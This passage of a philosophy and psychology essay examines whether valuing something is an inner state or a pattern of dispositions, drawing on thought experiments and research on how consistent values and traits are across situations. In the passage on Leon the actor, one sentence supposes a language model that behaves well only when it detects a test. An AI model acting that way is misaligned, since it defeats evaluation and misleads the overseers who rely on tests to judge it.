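Researchers calculate socioeconomic status, for example, from income, education and neighborhood. A raise in salary therefore increases a person's status, but the higher status doesn't cause the raise.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use the reflective model are committed to a trait that exists independently of the test. These psychologists treat a test score as an estimate, and an estimate can be wrong only if the person has a true level of the trait. The formative model doesn't require such a trait. The state account therefore fits naturally with the reflective model, and the view that a value is only a summary of responses fits with the formative one. On the summary view, someone who has Marta's score right can't be wrong about how honest she is, because she has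 no further quantity of honesty.

The network model is a third possibility, in which the responses sustain one another without a common cause:

responseᵢ = sum over j ≠ i of (linkᵢⱼ × responseⱼ) + errorᵢ

Psychologists have used models of this sort for depression, where poor sleep makes people tired and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. Honest responses could be linked in a similar way. Marta's friends know that she is frank, so they ask her difficult questions, and she gets used to answering them. She remembers correcting a bill that was wrong in her favor, and when she has a chance to mislead someone, she thinks of herself as a person who doesn't do that. Dennett's second set of pictures is a rough analogy, since each dot in them adjusts to its neighbors.

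### Why correlations may not decide

Researchers might measure four honest responses in many people and find that every pair correlates at 0.5. A common cause can explain this if each response has a loading of about 0.71, because the correlation between two responses is the product of their loadings. A network can explain it equally well if each response rises by about 0.16 of a unit for every unit increase in each of the others, and the errors are independent and equally large. The formative model also fits, because researchers can calculate a weighted sum of the four responses whatever the correlations are.

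Correlations can still count against a common cause. If a single trait produces four responses and their errors are independent, then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because each of these products equals the product of all four loadings. Data that clearly break the rule show that one common cause isn't the whole story. Data that obey it show much less, since a network with suitable links obeys it as well.

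Borsboom and colleagues give examples in which a good fit doesn't show that a model is correct. If people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test questions, the data fit a standard reflective model perfectly, though no trait produced them. They also cite a proof that a model with several continuous traits implies the same correlations as a model that sorts people into types, if there is one more type than there are traits. Correlations alone therefore couldn't distinguish the five traits that many personality psychologists recognize from six types of people.

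### Interventions that would decide

The models predict different results if someone changes one response without changing what normally causes it. Suppose new software finds billing errors and prompts people to report them, so they correct more bills without thinking any more about honesty. If honesty is a common cause, the other three responses should not change. In the network above, raising the first response by one unit and holding it there would eventually raise each of the other three by about 0.24.

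| Intervention | Common cause (reflective) | Summary (formative) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one response directly | The others stay the same. | The score changes by that response's weight. The model makes no prediction about the others. | The change spreads to the linked responses. |
| Change the supposed common cause | All the responses change in proportion to their loadings. | The model contains no such cause. | The model contains no such cause. A change has to start in some of the responses. |
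| Stop the responses from influencing one another | They still correlate. | The score is calculated as before. The model makes no prediction about the correlations. | The correlations disappear over time. |

Few real interventions are this clean. If Marta takes a course on writing honest references and then becomes franker with patients, the new habit may have spread through a network, or the course may have strengthened a conviction that affects both. Timing could help to distinguish these explanations. In a network, the change should spread step by step, starting with the responses most closely linked to references, whereas a stronger conviction could affect all the responses as soon as there were occasions for them.

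The software experiment would also tell us mainly about differences between groups of people. Borsboom and colleagues warn against applying such results to an individual. They argue that when we say Einstein would have done worse on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent, we are really comparing him with other people. Height is different, because we can put Einstein in platform shoes and see that he reaches a shelf that a taller man could reach. They also report simulations in which each person's responses followed a different model. A simple model with one or two traits still fitted the group very well at any one time, even though the model was wrong about most of the people in it.

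Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within the person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences*, replied that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. For Marta, the assumption would be that making her less honest has the same effects as replacing her with a less honest woman. To check this, researchers would have to follow her own responses over time and preferably change some of them.

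The pattern theorist's view fares best if Marta's honest responses form a network. Her refusal would then be partly an effect of her other honest responses, and because those are distinct from the refusal, her colleague could cite the rest of the pattern as a cause without circularity. If her habits turned out to be separate, the value would summarize them and help people predict her behavior, but her habit about references would explain the refusal. A common cause would suit the state theorist better, though that cause might be something other than valuing honesty. For example, Piotr has answered honestly on his tax forms for years because he fears an audit.

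## Whether judging something appropriate amounts to valuing it

Ines, an invented anthropologist, has lived in a fishing village for three years and knows exactly what the villagers find appropriate. They fall silent when they pass the burial ground, for example, and never mention a drowned man's debts to his widow. They have hundreds of such standards, many with exceptions, and elders who disagree about a difficult case sometimes ask Ines for her opinion. She follows the standards because the villagers would otherwise stop talking to her. But she doesn't care about the standards or the village's dead, and she would be just as content to record the opposite customs.

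If valuing respect for the dead consisted in regularly judging which conduct toward them is appropriate, Ines would value it at least as much as any villager, but she clearly doesn't. Counting the judgments she would make, as well as those she has made, wouldn't distinguish her from the villagers, because she would also agree with them about cases that have never come up.

### Knowing a standard and accepting it

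One could object that Ines isn't really judging. When she tells a visitor that he mustn't whistle at the burial ground, she means that the villagers' standards forbid it, and she takes no stand on whether those standards deserve respect. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described statements of this kind in the 1970s. For example, a man who eats meat can tell a vegetarian friend not to try a dish that contains it, though he sees nothing wrong with eating it. If we count only the judgments people make on their own behalf, Ines has made none about the dead. But then we need to know what makes a judgment someone's own. We can't tell from the verdict, since Ines and the villagers use the same words about the same conduct.

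H. L. A. Hart answered a similar question about rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). An observer who watches traffic can predict that drivers will stop at a red light, as people predict rain from clouds. For the drivers, the red light is also a reason to stop. Hart says they take the internal point of view toward the rule, because they use it as a standard for their own conduct, criticize people who break it, and accept that others may criticize them. Ines is like an observer who knows all this about a group but doesn't accept its rules herself. If she whistles at the graves by accident, she worries about her research, but she doesn't think she has done anything wrong.

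Accepting a rule in Hart's sense requires less than valuing it. He says people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, from habit, or because they want to do as others do, and need not feel anything in particular. A judge may apply the rules on wills for thirty years, and sharply correct lawyers who forget them, without valuing the rules.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes the attitudes involved more finely in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2017). A villager may think that people should be silent at the graves, which is a personal normative belief. She may also expect the others to be silent (an empirical expectation) and expect them to think that she should be (a normative expectation). In Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform as long as they have both expectations. Ines has both and prefers to conform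 while she lives in the village, but she lacks the personal normative belief.

These distinctions let us describe a village in which nobody values the silence. Every villager privately finds it pointless but thinks that everyone else cares about it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The villagers would go on hushing their children and frowning at strangers, and Ines would find nothing irregular in their judgments. A personal normative belief isn't enough for valuing either. A man may sincerely think that people should look after their parents' graves, yet not care whether anyone looks after his own parents' graves.

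People can also value something without expecting others to care about it. In his part of the 1989 symposium with Lewis, Michael Smith discusses a citizen of Leningrad who loves the city because he grew up there. He knows that people who grow up in Berlin love Berlin, and it would be absurd for him to disapprove of them. Smith thinks caring about justice is different, because people who care about it believe that those who don't are making a mistake. The man from Leningrad may still judge that a neighbor who deserts the city has acted badly. Some judgments probably come with his love of the city, then, but his love could hardly consist in them.

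### What Ines lacks

Smith distinguishes recognizing a norm from embracing it. One of his examples, taken from Philippa Foot, is the rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person requires an answer in the third person. Smith says that, "very roughly", a person has to want to answer letters that way to embrace the rule.

This needs refining to fit Ines, who does want to keep silent at the graves because she wants to go on working in the village. Chris Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in the thin sense of being disposed to try to get it. Ines wants the silence only in the thin sense. Jahn and Beck think either account of valuing could use genuine attraction. A state theorist can treat it as a special kind of mental state, and a pattern theorist as a set of dispositions to feel and deliberate in certain ways.

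Other philosophers have looked for the missing element in what a person thinks is good. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson describes a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face but sees nothing good in doing so. In a passage that Jahn and Beck quote, Watson says a person's values are the principles and ends that he sets out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good life. This account gives the right answer about Ines, because in such a moment she would talk about knowledge and friendship and wouldn't mention the village's dead.

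Jahn and Beck think that Watson's wording suggests an inner state, since calm reflection would be a good way to find out what one's inner states represent as good. But one can also read it as saying that the person would set out these principles if he were calm and honest with himself. A pattern theorist can add this disposition to the profile. On either reading, the account's conditions for valuing something seem too weak, because a man could calmly list music as part of a good life and have no interest in it. Watson himself wrote in 1987 that people can fail to value what they judge valuable.

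Smith's (1992) account of valuing is similar. He says that to value something is to believe it valuable, which means believing that we have normative reason to act in certain ways toward it. In *Valuing Anger*, Kauppinen (2017) objects that he values his own children more than other people's but doesn't think they are more valuable. Smith could answer that a parent has more reason to look after her own children, whatever their value, and that she knows this. This answer seems good, but it doesn't help with the man who thinks well of music but ignores it.

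Richard Holton also objected to Smith's account, which he took to say, roughly, that what we value is what we would desire if we were fully rational. The Muggletonians, an English sect that began in the seventeenth century, thought that reason was the path to evil. They believed that their fully rational selves would blaspheme against God, but they didn't value blasphemy. Smith and John Bigelow replied that Holton's reading of the account was too rationalistic. Their reply is convincing if the Muggletonians meant something different by "reason" than Smith does.

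Smith's view has the advantage that it can allow Barak to still value the partnership while depressed. Smith discusses Michael Stocker's observation that a depressed person may see all the good he could do and lack the will to do it. According to Smith, someone who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is, to that extent, irrational. Barak's depression could therefore have broken the normal connection between his belief and his motives while leaving the belief in place. But this explanation works only if the belief is a stored representation, since Barak has lost most of the dispositions that would otherwise make it up.

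Lewis defines a value by what we would be disposed to value, so he can't define valuing as believing something to be a value without circularity. He explains valuing in terms of desire instead. His example is a thoughtful addict who wants his high but hates wanting it. Lewis says that the addict doesn't value the high but values an ordinary, sober state of mind, because that is what he desires to desire.

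Ines's case may raise a problem for this proposal too. Her work would be easier if keeping the silence came naturally to her, so she might wish that she wanted to keep it for its own sake. She would then desire to desire it, but she still wouldn't value it. Someone defending Lewis could reply that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake. Ines wants it as an aid to research, so she wouldn't count as valuing the silence.

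It is unclear whether a desire to desire something is an inner state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire says that the only essential feature of wanting something is being disposed to act in certain ways. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about it are inessential. On that theory, the addict's wish to want a sober life is a disposition to do things that would change his wants, such as moving away from his dealer. Lewis would then have added more dispositions, though far fewer than Schwitzgebel includes in his profiles. Jahn and Beck point out that a supporter of this theory could still identify the desire with whatever representation causes the actions, which would make it a state account.

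The addict may be poor evidence for Lewis in any case. In a 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe describes three versions of a woman named Sandra. In one, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In another, she feels an aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that people pay attention to which side of Sandra draws her toward something good, and that her second-order desires don't explain their answers.

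In the third version, neither option is obviously better. Sandra stays up at night reading about one college subject, but when she reflects, she always thinks she should drop it and concentrate on another. Knobe reports that most people see the attraction to the first subject as coming from her true self, although she wishes she didn't feel it.

Knobe's post summarizes this research without giving sample sizes or results. It is also about Sandra's true self, which may not be the same as what she values. One could think that her true self loves the first subject but that she values the second. So the post doesn't refute Lewis, but it gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to the addict, since our belief that sobriety is better for him might be the only reason we say he values it.

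Samuel Scheffler complains that accounts like these leave out emotion. In 2011 he proposed that valuing something involves at least four elements:

1. a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy
2. a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the context
3. a disposition to experience these emotions as merited or appropriate
4. a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action when deliberating

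If a storm washed away the burial ground, the villagers would grieve. Ines would take notes and could correctly say that grief was appropriate, but she wouldn't feel it, and Scheffler's third element concerns emotions that a person has. A judgment of appropriateness is still part of valuing on his account, because a villager who values the dead experiences her own grief as appropriate.

Kauppinen also thinks that valuing requires both the emotion and the view that it is warranted. If a man cares a great deal about a rival's opinion of him but thinks it doesn't deserve his attention, it would be odd to say that he values it. Kauppinen adds that some kinds of valuing involve anger. Someone who values the Great Barrier Reef may not expect everyone to love it, but he may think that everyone has a compelling reason not to destroy it. If he were only sad when people harmed the reef, he might wish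 they acted differently, but he wouldn't be holding them to a standard. Ines may be sorry that a stranger whistled, because the elders will be in a bad mood all day, but she isn't angry with him. Hart thought that people could accept a rule without any special feeling, so Kauppinen asks for more than Hart did.

Three of Scheffler's four elements are dispositions. The fourth is a belief, and he concedes that readers who don't share some of his other views about value could drop it, which would leave something close to Schwitzgebel's profile. Jahn and Beck note, however, that Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" the four elements. They could be what valuing consists in or its usual effects. Scheffler also allows that even believing something valuable may bring some emotional vulnerability, and a state theorist can take this to mean that the belief is an inner state that causes the emotions.

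Ines's case therefore refutes the claim that regular judgments of appropriateness are enough for valuing, but it doesn't refute the pattern account, because a pattern theorist can describe everything she lacks as a disposition. She isn't disposed to grieve or be angry, and once her research was over she would whistle at the graves if nobody could hear.

### The same conduct from different sources

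The pattern account is harder to test with agents whose outward conduct never reveals a difference in their values. A pattern theorist can say that such agents would act differently in some situation that hasn't come up, or that they think and feel differently. If neither is true, the theorist can deny that their values differ.

In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), Putnam imagined super-Spartans who feel pain and dislike it, but whose adults have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince or scream. He then imagined people who won't even admit that they feel pain, and whose children are born with the same restraint. We can similarly imagine a village where people love their dead but never show it in anything they say or do.

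A pattern theorist might say that a super-Spartan is still disposed to scream, since he would scream if he gave up his ideology. *Whimsical Desires* warns against allowing just any triggering condition in such replies. A man would then be disposed to create universes, because he would create them if he became a god who wanted to. The paper adopts Galen Strawson's limit that the condition can't include turning something into an agent. Otherwise a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if it were organized like a certain opera lover. But excluding every change in an agent would be too strict, since the opera lover himself applauds only when he comes to believe that the opera has ended.

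A theory of values must also exclude triggering conditions that supply the very value we are trying to detect. Ines would grieve for the village's dead if she came to love them, but this doesn't mean she is disposed to grieve in the sense that matters for valuing. The reply about the super-Spartan respects this limit, because giving up his ideology of restraint wouldn't create his pain. The reply is less convincing for people born with the restraint, because they might have to become very different people before they could scream.

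A better reply for pattern theorists is that the super-Spartans have different inner responses from people who feel no pain. Schwitzgebel counts feelings as part of the profile, so he can say that a villager who grieves in secret has much of the profile of someone who loves the dead. Putnam's example is then a problem only for theories that restrict the pattern to outward conduct, and it doesn't show that there must also be a state underlying the grief.

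"Psychologism and Behaviorism" (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that behaves the right way but has no inner life. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that can fit into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If the programmers always choose the line an honest person would type, the machine also gives the verdicts an honest person would give.

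Nobody could build Block's machine, because if a visitor could choose among 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations. But his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, since he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. The pattern account is a claim about what valuing is, so a counterexample to it also needs only to be possible in principle.

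Testing the machine on new situations doesn't help much to distinguish it from Marta, because it has a stored answer to every question anyone can ask within the hour. It would fail after that, but Marta would also start talking nonsense after enough days without sleep, and we can always imagine a longer table. Dennett's test for real patterns doesn't rule the machine out either. A short rule could summarize its verdicts as well as Marta's, even though the machine looks them up in an enormous table.

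The reply about inner responses works much better. The machine doesn't weigh a patient's interests before it answers, and presumably it never feels uneasy. On Schwitzgebel's account, it has the part of the profile that concerns speech and almost nothing else. Someone who identifies values with patterns in verdicts can't give this reply and has to accept that the machine values honesty.

The machine also casts some doubt on the idea that the source of a pattern never matters. On the pattern account, Marta could value honesty even if her profile came from three unconnected habits. The machine has something like 10⁶⁰ unconnected habits, so deleting its answer about tax forms would leave all the others the same. Its answers agree with one another because the programmers wrote them with one standard in mind. The programmers' honesty therefore explains the pattern, and nothing comparable in the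 machine does.

We could imagine a more elaborate machine that also has feelings, with a separate table entry for each pang of unease. Schwitzgebel would probably say that this machine values honesty, since he would ascribe values to aliens made of solid balsa wood if they had the right profile. Many people would hesitate to agree. A state theorist can explain their hesitation by saying that nothing in the machine represents honesty as valuable. But they might also hesitate because the machine's responses are so loosely connected, and a pattern theorist could require some connection among the responses without requiring a representation.

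The last case is Leon, an actor who took on the part of an honest man at twenty and played it until he died. Whether he valued honesty depends on how we complete the story. Perhaps he would have dropped the part if the pay had stopped. Then he would have acted differently from an honest man in a situation that never arose. Piotr would likewise act differently with a form nobody could check, as would a language model that behaves well only when it detects a test. In that case, the pattern theorist can say, without considering Leon's feelings, that he didn't value honesty.

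But perhaps Leon despised the part, though nothing would have made him drop it, and thought after every truthful answer how stupid honest people are. His conduct would never reveal his contempt, but the pattern theorist can treat him like Henrik, the dutiful husband who would be relieved if his wife left.

In a third version, Leon began by pretending, but after some years he feels uneasy when he misleads people and thinks he is right to. He gives weight to the truth in his decisions, and he would go on doing so without pay or an audience. Here the pattern theorist should say that Leon values honesty, and this seems right. Many people acquire values by first copying someone who has them. If people generally decide what to do by predicting what someone like them would do, as Leibo and colleagues propose, then starting with a role can't count against Leon's valuing honesty.

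A state theorist might insist that Leon is still pretending, and that his inner state represents honesty as valuable only within the pretense. But someone who is pretending usually knows how to stop, or has plans for when the pretense is over. If Leon has no such plans and would be baffled by a request to stop, it is hard to see how he is still pretending. The state theorist could more plausibly say that Leon did come to value honesty, when he formed the right inner state. On the pattern account, the change could have been so gradual that there was no first day on which he valued it.

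## How consistent people's values are from one situation to another

Marta fills in her tax form truthfully, so her friends expect her to tell a buyer about her car's failing clutch. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this kind of expectation on American schoolchildren and published their results in 1928. They gave the children chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed that nobody would find out. In some tests, the children marked their own papers, not knowing that the researchers had already copied them. In others, they could pocket coins that came with a puzzle.

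Children who were dishonest in one test of honesty were often honest in another. According to the Macmillan textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child would cheat on a test barely helped predict whether the same child would steal money.

This result is a problem for anyone who thinks that most children either value honesty or don't, but it doesn't favor either account of valuing. A pattern theorist can say that few of the children had enough of the profile to count as valuing honesty, and a state theorist can say that many valued it but wanted the coins or the good mark more. The result counts against the simpler idea that honesty is a single inner force strong enough to decide most cases.

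### What a low correlation means

Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on personality traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations between people's behavior in different situations were generally low. He later wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places". They had assumed that if personality was stable, people would rank about the same relative to each other in every situation, so the most conscientious child in one would be near the top in the next.

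Bay Path University's *Rotter and Mischel* describes how Mischel, like other critics of traits, objected to inferring lasting mental causes from people's responses. That objection counts against careless versions of the state account. But Mischel's evidence is just as much a problem for a pattern theorist who thinks of values as broad regularities, because he doubted that the regularities were broad.

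People can be quite consistent even when the correlation between situations is low. If Ada never cheats at school but always pockets loose coins, and Ben never takes money but copies answers whenever he can, anyone who knows them can predict what each will do. But Ada ranks above Ben on a test of cheating and below him on a test of stealing, so a class of children like them would produce a negative correlation. Gordon Allport objected to Hartshorne and May's conclusion because he thought the children might have been consistent, but not all in the same way.

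The result also depends on what the researcher counts as the same behavior. Someone who scored every false statement as dishonest would find Marta dishonest in three cases out of six. Roger Burton reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's data in 1963 and found some evidence of a general tendency to be honest, though not a strong one.

More recent research often tests adults, who may, for example, roll a die in private and earn more if they report a higher number. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies of cheating to measure how closely cheating is related to basic personality traits. Earlier studies had established that people who score high on Honesty-Humility cheat less, but had measured the size of the link only imprecisely. Such a link shows that a general description of a person can help predict whether she lies about a die roll. To learn whether she is also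 honest in other situations, researchers would have to observe her in them.

### Averages

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. Luck, mood and the details of the occasion affect each act, but their effects tend to cancel out over many acts.

The reasoning is easy to follow in symbols. Suppose researchers score people's honesty in many situations and put every score on a scale with a variance of 1. The scores from any two situations correlate at r. The researchers add up each person's scores in k situations, and then in k others. Every score in the first group has a covariance of r with every score in the second, so the two totals have a covariance of k²r. Each total has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because it contains k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of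 r. The correlation between the totals is the covariance divided by the variance:

k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and psychologists call its result the reliability of the total or average. If single situations correlate at only 0.2, the reliability over 25 of them is 5 / 5.8, or about 0.86. Someone who is more honest than most people over one set of 25 situations will very probably be more honest than most over another set of 25.

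Predicting a single new act is much harder. The correlation between an average and one new situation is the square root of r times the reliability, which gives these figures when r is 0.2:

| Situations in the average | Correlation with an average over as many new situations | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

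The figure in the last column can't rise above 0.45, the square root of 0.2, however many situations go into the average. So Epstein and Mischel can both be right. An employer who wants to know how often Marta will mislead people over the next ten years should think about averages, but the last column applies to a man who is buying one car from her.

A reliability of 0.86 does not by itself show that something inside people makes them more or less honest, because the formula contains only k and r, and r can have many sources. Suppose that 25 unrelated things affect how honest people are, such as fear of auditors, a strict first boss or respect for doctors. Each situation involves five of them, picked at random and equally important. Any two situations then share one influence on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.2, and an average over 25 situations again has a reliability of about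 0.86. Yet a typical influence matters in only one situation out of five, and none matters in all of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the same point about intelligence in 1916.

Surroundings can also keep a person's average steady. If Piotr works in an office where auditors come every month, his record will be excellent year after year. Epstein warned that averaging over the wrong things can lose information. Averaging all of Piotr's forms together would hide the difference between those that someone will check and those that nobody will.

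A person's average behavior could be stable because of one conviction, many separate habits, or a workplace that enforces its rules. A stable average fits a reflective model, in which a common cause produces the behaviors, but a formative score, which combines the behaviors, would be equally stable. Epstein's reply does help defend the view that values are patterns against Mischel, because it shows that a broad regularity can exist even when it is barely visible in any two acts.

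### If this situation, then that response

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for a pattern in the differences in behavior between situations, which averaging treats as noise. In a study published in 1994, observers spent weeks at a residential summer camp recording how children behaved when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child's reaction with what was normal for the group in that situation.

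One child might be unusually aggressive when an adult warned him but milder than most when other children teased him, while another might show the reverse. The two could have the same average level of aggression despite their different patterns. Shoda and colleagues found that many of these profiles stayed recognizable from one set of occasions to another. The stability was moderate and varied with the kind of behavior. The camp was for children with social difficulties, so the result may not be as strong for adults at work.

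The pattern account fits these profiles well, because a disposition is already conditional on the situation. Marta's value was always supposed to include bluffing at poker and telling the truth about poker debts. But a stable profile isn't yet a value. If we list what a child does in each of five situations, we can better predict what he will do when one of them recurs, but not what he will do in a sixth. People who say that Marta values honesty expect to learn something about what she does with cars from what she does with references. They can do this only if the entries in her profile follow from some shorter description, such as her colleague's rule about losses that people never agreed to risk. Shoda and colleagues showed that the entries are stable, which they could be with or without such a rule.

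Mischel explained the profiles by an inner structure. *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009* (Mischel, 2009) connects his early book with his later model, the Cognitive-Affective Processing System. In this model, a person has a stable network of expectations, goals, feelings and ways of interpreting events, and each situation activates part of it. For example, a child who expects adults to be unfair will react badly to a warning, and one who expects other children to reject him will react badly to teasing. This model is close to a state account, even though many psychologists remember Mischel for denying that personality exists.

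Mischel's model predicts stable profiles, but so does the theory that each child has a few separate habits. To tell the two apart, someone would have to change one part of the supposed structure. If a counselor persuaded the first child that adults are usually fair, Mischel's model implies that the child should become calmer with teachers and parents as well as with camp staff. If the child just has separate habits, the shouting at camp staff might stop without any change in how the child behaves toward teachers and parents.

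William Fleeson studied how people's behavior varies from moment to moment. Several times a day for a few weeks, his participants used small computers they carried with them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well words for various traits described what they were doing at the time. A typical person's behavior varied so much that, within a couple of weeks, she might be as outgoing as a very extraverted person usually is and as quiet as a very introverted one. But her average hardly changed from one week to the next, and neither did the amount by which she varied.

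Feelings show the same combination, which matters for any account that includes feelings in the profile. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen collected 3,512 reports from 42 people at randomly chosen moments. Single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but average levels were often consistent across situations and stable over time. People also differed in how consistent they were, and those who were consistent across one pair of situations tended to be consistent across others.

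Fleeson proposed treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behavior, including its center and spread. A pattern theorist could treat a value in much the same way. Marta would then value honesty if her conduct over time had the right distribution, and one cowardly afternoon would fall near its edge. A state theorist would say that something in her keeps bringing her conduct back toward the center. The ratings fit both descriptions. The participants rated their own behavior, however, and may describe the same kind of act differently on good and bad days.

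### Schwartz's definition

In the cheating studies, honesty is a behavior, but psychologists who study values usually follow Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a belief about a desirable, abstract goal that motivates people and gives them a standard for judging acts and events. On his definition, values hold across situations, whereas norms and attitudes concern particular acts or settings. He distinguishes ten kinds of values, including achievement, conformity, benevolence and self-direction (independent thought and action). They form a circle in which neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict.

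Taken literally, this is a state account, since the belief that a goal is desirable comes before the acts it motivates. Schwartz also says that a value influences what people do only when it is important to them and relevant in the context. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* explains how he can hold both views by distinguishing value traits from value states. A value trait is the general goal that guides a person over the years, while a value state is a value as it is active on a given occasion. ("State" here means a passing condition, unlike in "state account".) Marta could then still value honesty even when that value is inactive at the poker table.

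The distinction makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. A follower of Schwartz can explain away any lapse by saying the situation didn't activate the value, much as Piotr's friends could say that love of money masked his honesty.

### The same person as daughter, student and citizen

Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, tested whether the importance of a value depends on the role a person has in mind. Adolescents rated 12 goals, such as being creative, obedient or successful, on a six-point scale, once as a family member, once as a student and once as an Israeli or a German. Being honest was one of the goals used to measure benevolence.

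The first study covered 2,008 adolescents from the majority group in Israel or Germany. For every value, those who gave it more weight than others did in one role tended to do so in the other roles too. The average correlation between roles was 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. These correlations measure how people rank relative to each other, so everyone's priorities could still shift together from one role to another. In earlier work by Daniel and Knafo, people in their role as students gave achievement a lot of weight and benevolence fairly little.

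We would expect correlations near zero if every role had its own unconnected standards, and much higher correlations than those observed if each person simply consulted one stored ranking of goals, especially since the participants answered for all the roles in one sitting. Imprecise measurement probably explains part of why the correlations were not higher. Each score came from three items, with an average reliability of 0.65. Dividing the correlations by that figure, a standard rough correction, raises them to about 0.65 in Israel and 0.80 in Germany.

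Daniel and colleagues report a pilot study in which 48 adolescents answered the same questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.49. Changing roles within one sitting therefore made about as much difference as three and a half weeks in the same role. The researchers conclude that the role matters, since participants could remember the answers they had just given and chose to answer differently. That seems right, but a correlation of only 0.49 after 24 days suggests that the questionnaire is an imprecise measure of people's values.

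In the second study, 2,016 adolescents from minorities in the same countries also rated the goals as members of their ethnic group. Among Arabs and former Soviet immigrants in Israel, these ratings correlated positively with their ratings in other roles. Among Turkish and former Soviet immigrants in Germany, the correlations for conformity and self-direction were negative, from −0.23 to −0.41. Those who gave either value more weight as members of their ethnic group tended to give it less weight as family members, students and Germans.

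These teenagers seem to hold one value at home and the opposite value among their own people, but Daniel and colleagues suggest another explanation. An immigrant girl in Bremen may feel that following her group's customs sets her apart from everyone around her, so conforming as a Turk is an act of independence. The same desire to be her own person could then lead her to rate conformity high in that role and low in her others. If so, her value stayed the same, but the words on the questionnaire meant different things to her on different pages.

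A state theorist will like this explanation because a single motive accounts for contrary answers. A pattern theorist can accept it too, and say that "conformity" was the wrong description of the pattern. Or the girl may have two sets of standards and switch between them. The Turkish participants answered in German, which might have made them more aware of a conflict between cultures. But immigrants from the former Soviet Union mostly used the majority's language in both countries, and the reversal appeared only in Germany.

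*Value Differentiation in Adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012) found that, among 3,497 adolescents, those aged about 16 distinguished more between family, school and country when rating their values than those aged about 11. Immigrants also distinguished more than the majority did, especially if they had moved countries themselves. Pope and Turner's theory might lead one to expect the opposite age difference, with values becoming more alike across roles as people grow up, because a shard comes to guide a child from more and more starting points. Older adolescents may just know better what is expected in each role. People can know what is appropriate without caring about it, so the ratings may partly measure that knowledge rather than values.

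### Which values last

People's stronger values seem to be more stable than their weaker ones, at least over time. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years. Participants chose the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five. The correlation between the first and last surveys averaged 0.55 across values.

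When the researchers estimated this correlation separately for people who care more and less about a given value, they found large differences. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. For personality traits, the average correlation was 0.75, and it changed little with the strength of the trait. Around the 80th percentile, values were about as stable as traits.

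The researchers explain this by proposing that acting on a value strengthens it, which makes the person more likely to act on it again. They also cite earlier work in which people's traditional values predicted related behavior a year later much better at the 90th percentile of importance (0.63) than at the 10th (0.22). Low correlations across a whole population may therefore come largely from people who never cared much about the value. If honesty is one of Marta's most important values, her friends have good reason to expect her to be consistently honest, even if most people's honesty varies.

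Benevolence, the kind of value under which Daniel and colleagues counted honesty, is an exception because it didn't become steadily more stable as it became more important. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure makes people act benevolently whatever their own priorities. More than 60% of the people who took the first values survey dropped out of the study, and they differed in many of their values from those who stayed.

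Both accounts can explain why important values last. On the state account, a goal that someone often acts on becomes more deeply embedded in her mind. On the pattern account, her responses may support one another, as in a network, and a fuller pattern has more such support. Lake and colleagues also conclude that values and traits are distinct, while Schwitzgebel compares having a value to having a trait. This isn't a serious problem for him, because he needs only to claim that both are profiles of dispositions, and one profile may be more stable than another. The surveys also measured values by forced choices and traits by ratings, which could account for part of the difference.

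### Defending an answer one did not give

All these studies of values rely on what people say about themselves, and a Swedish experiment gives some reason to distrust those reports. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people walking in a park a survey that asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. About half of them got general principles, and the rest got current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale.

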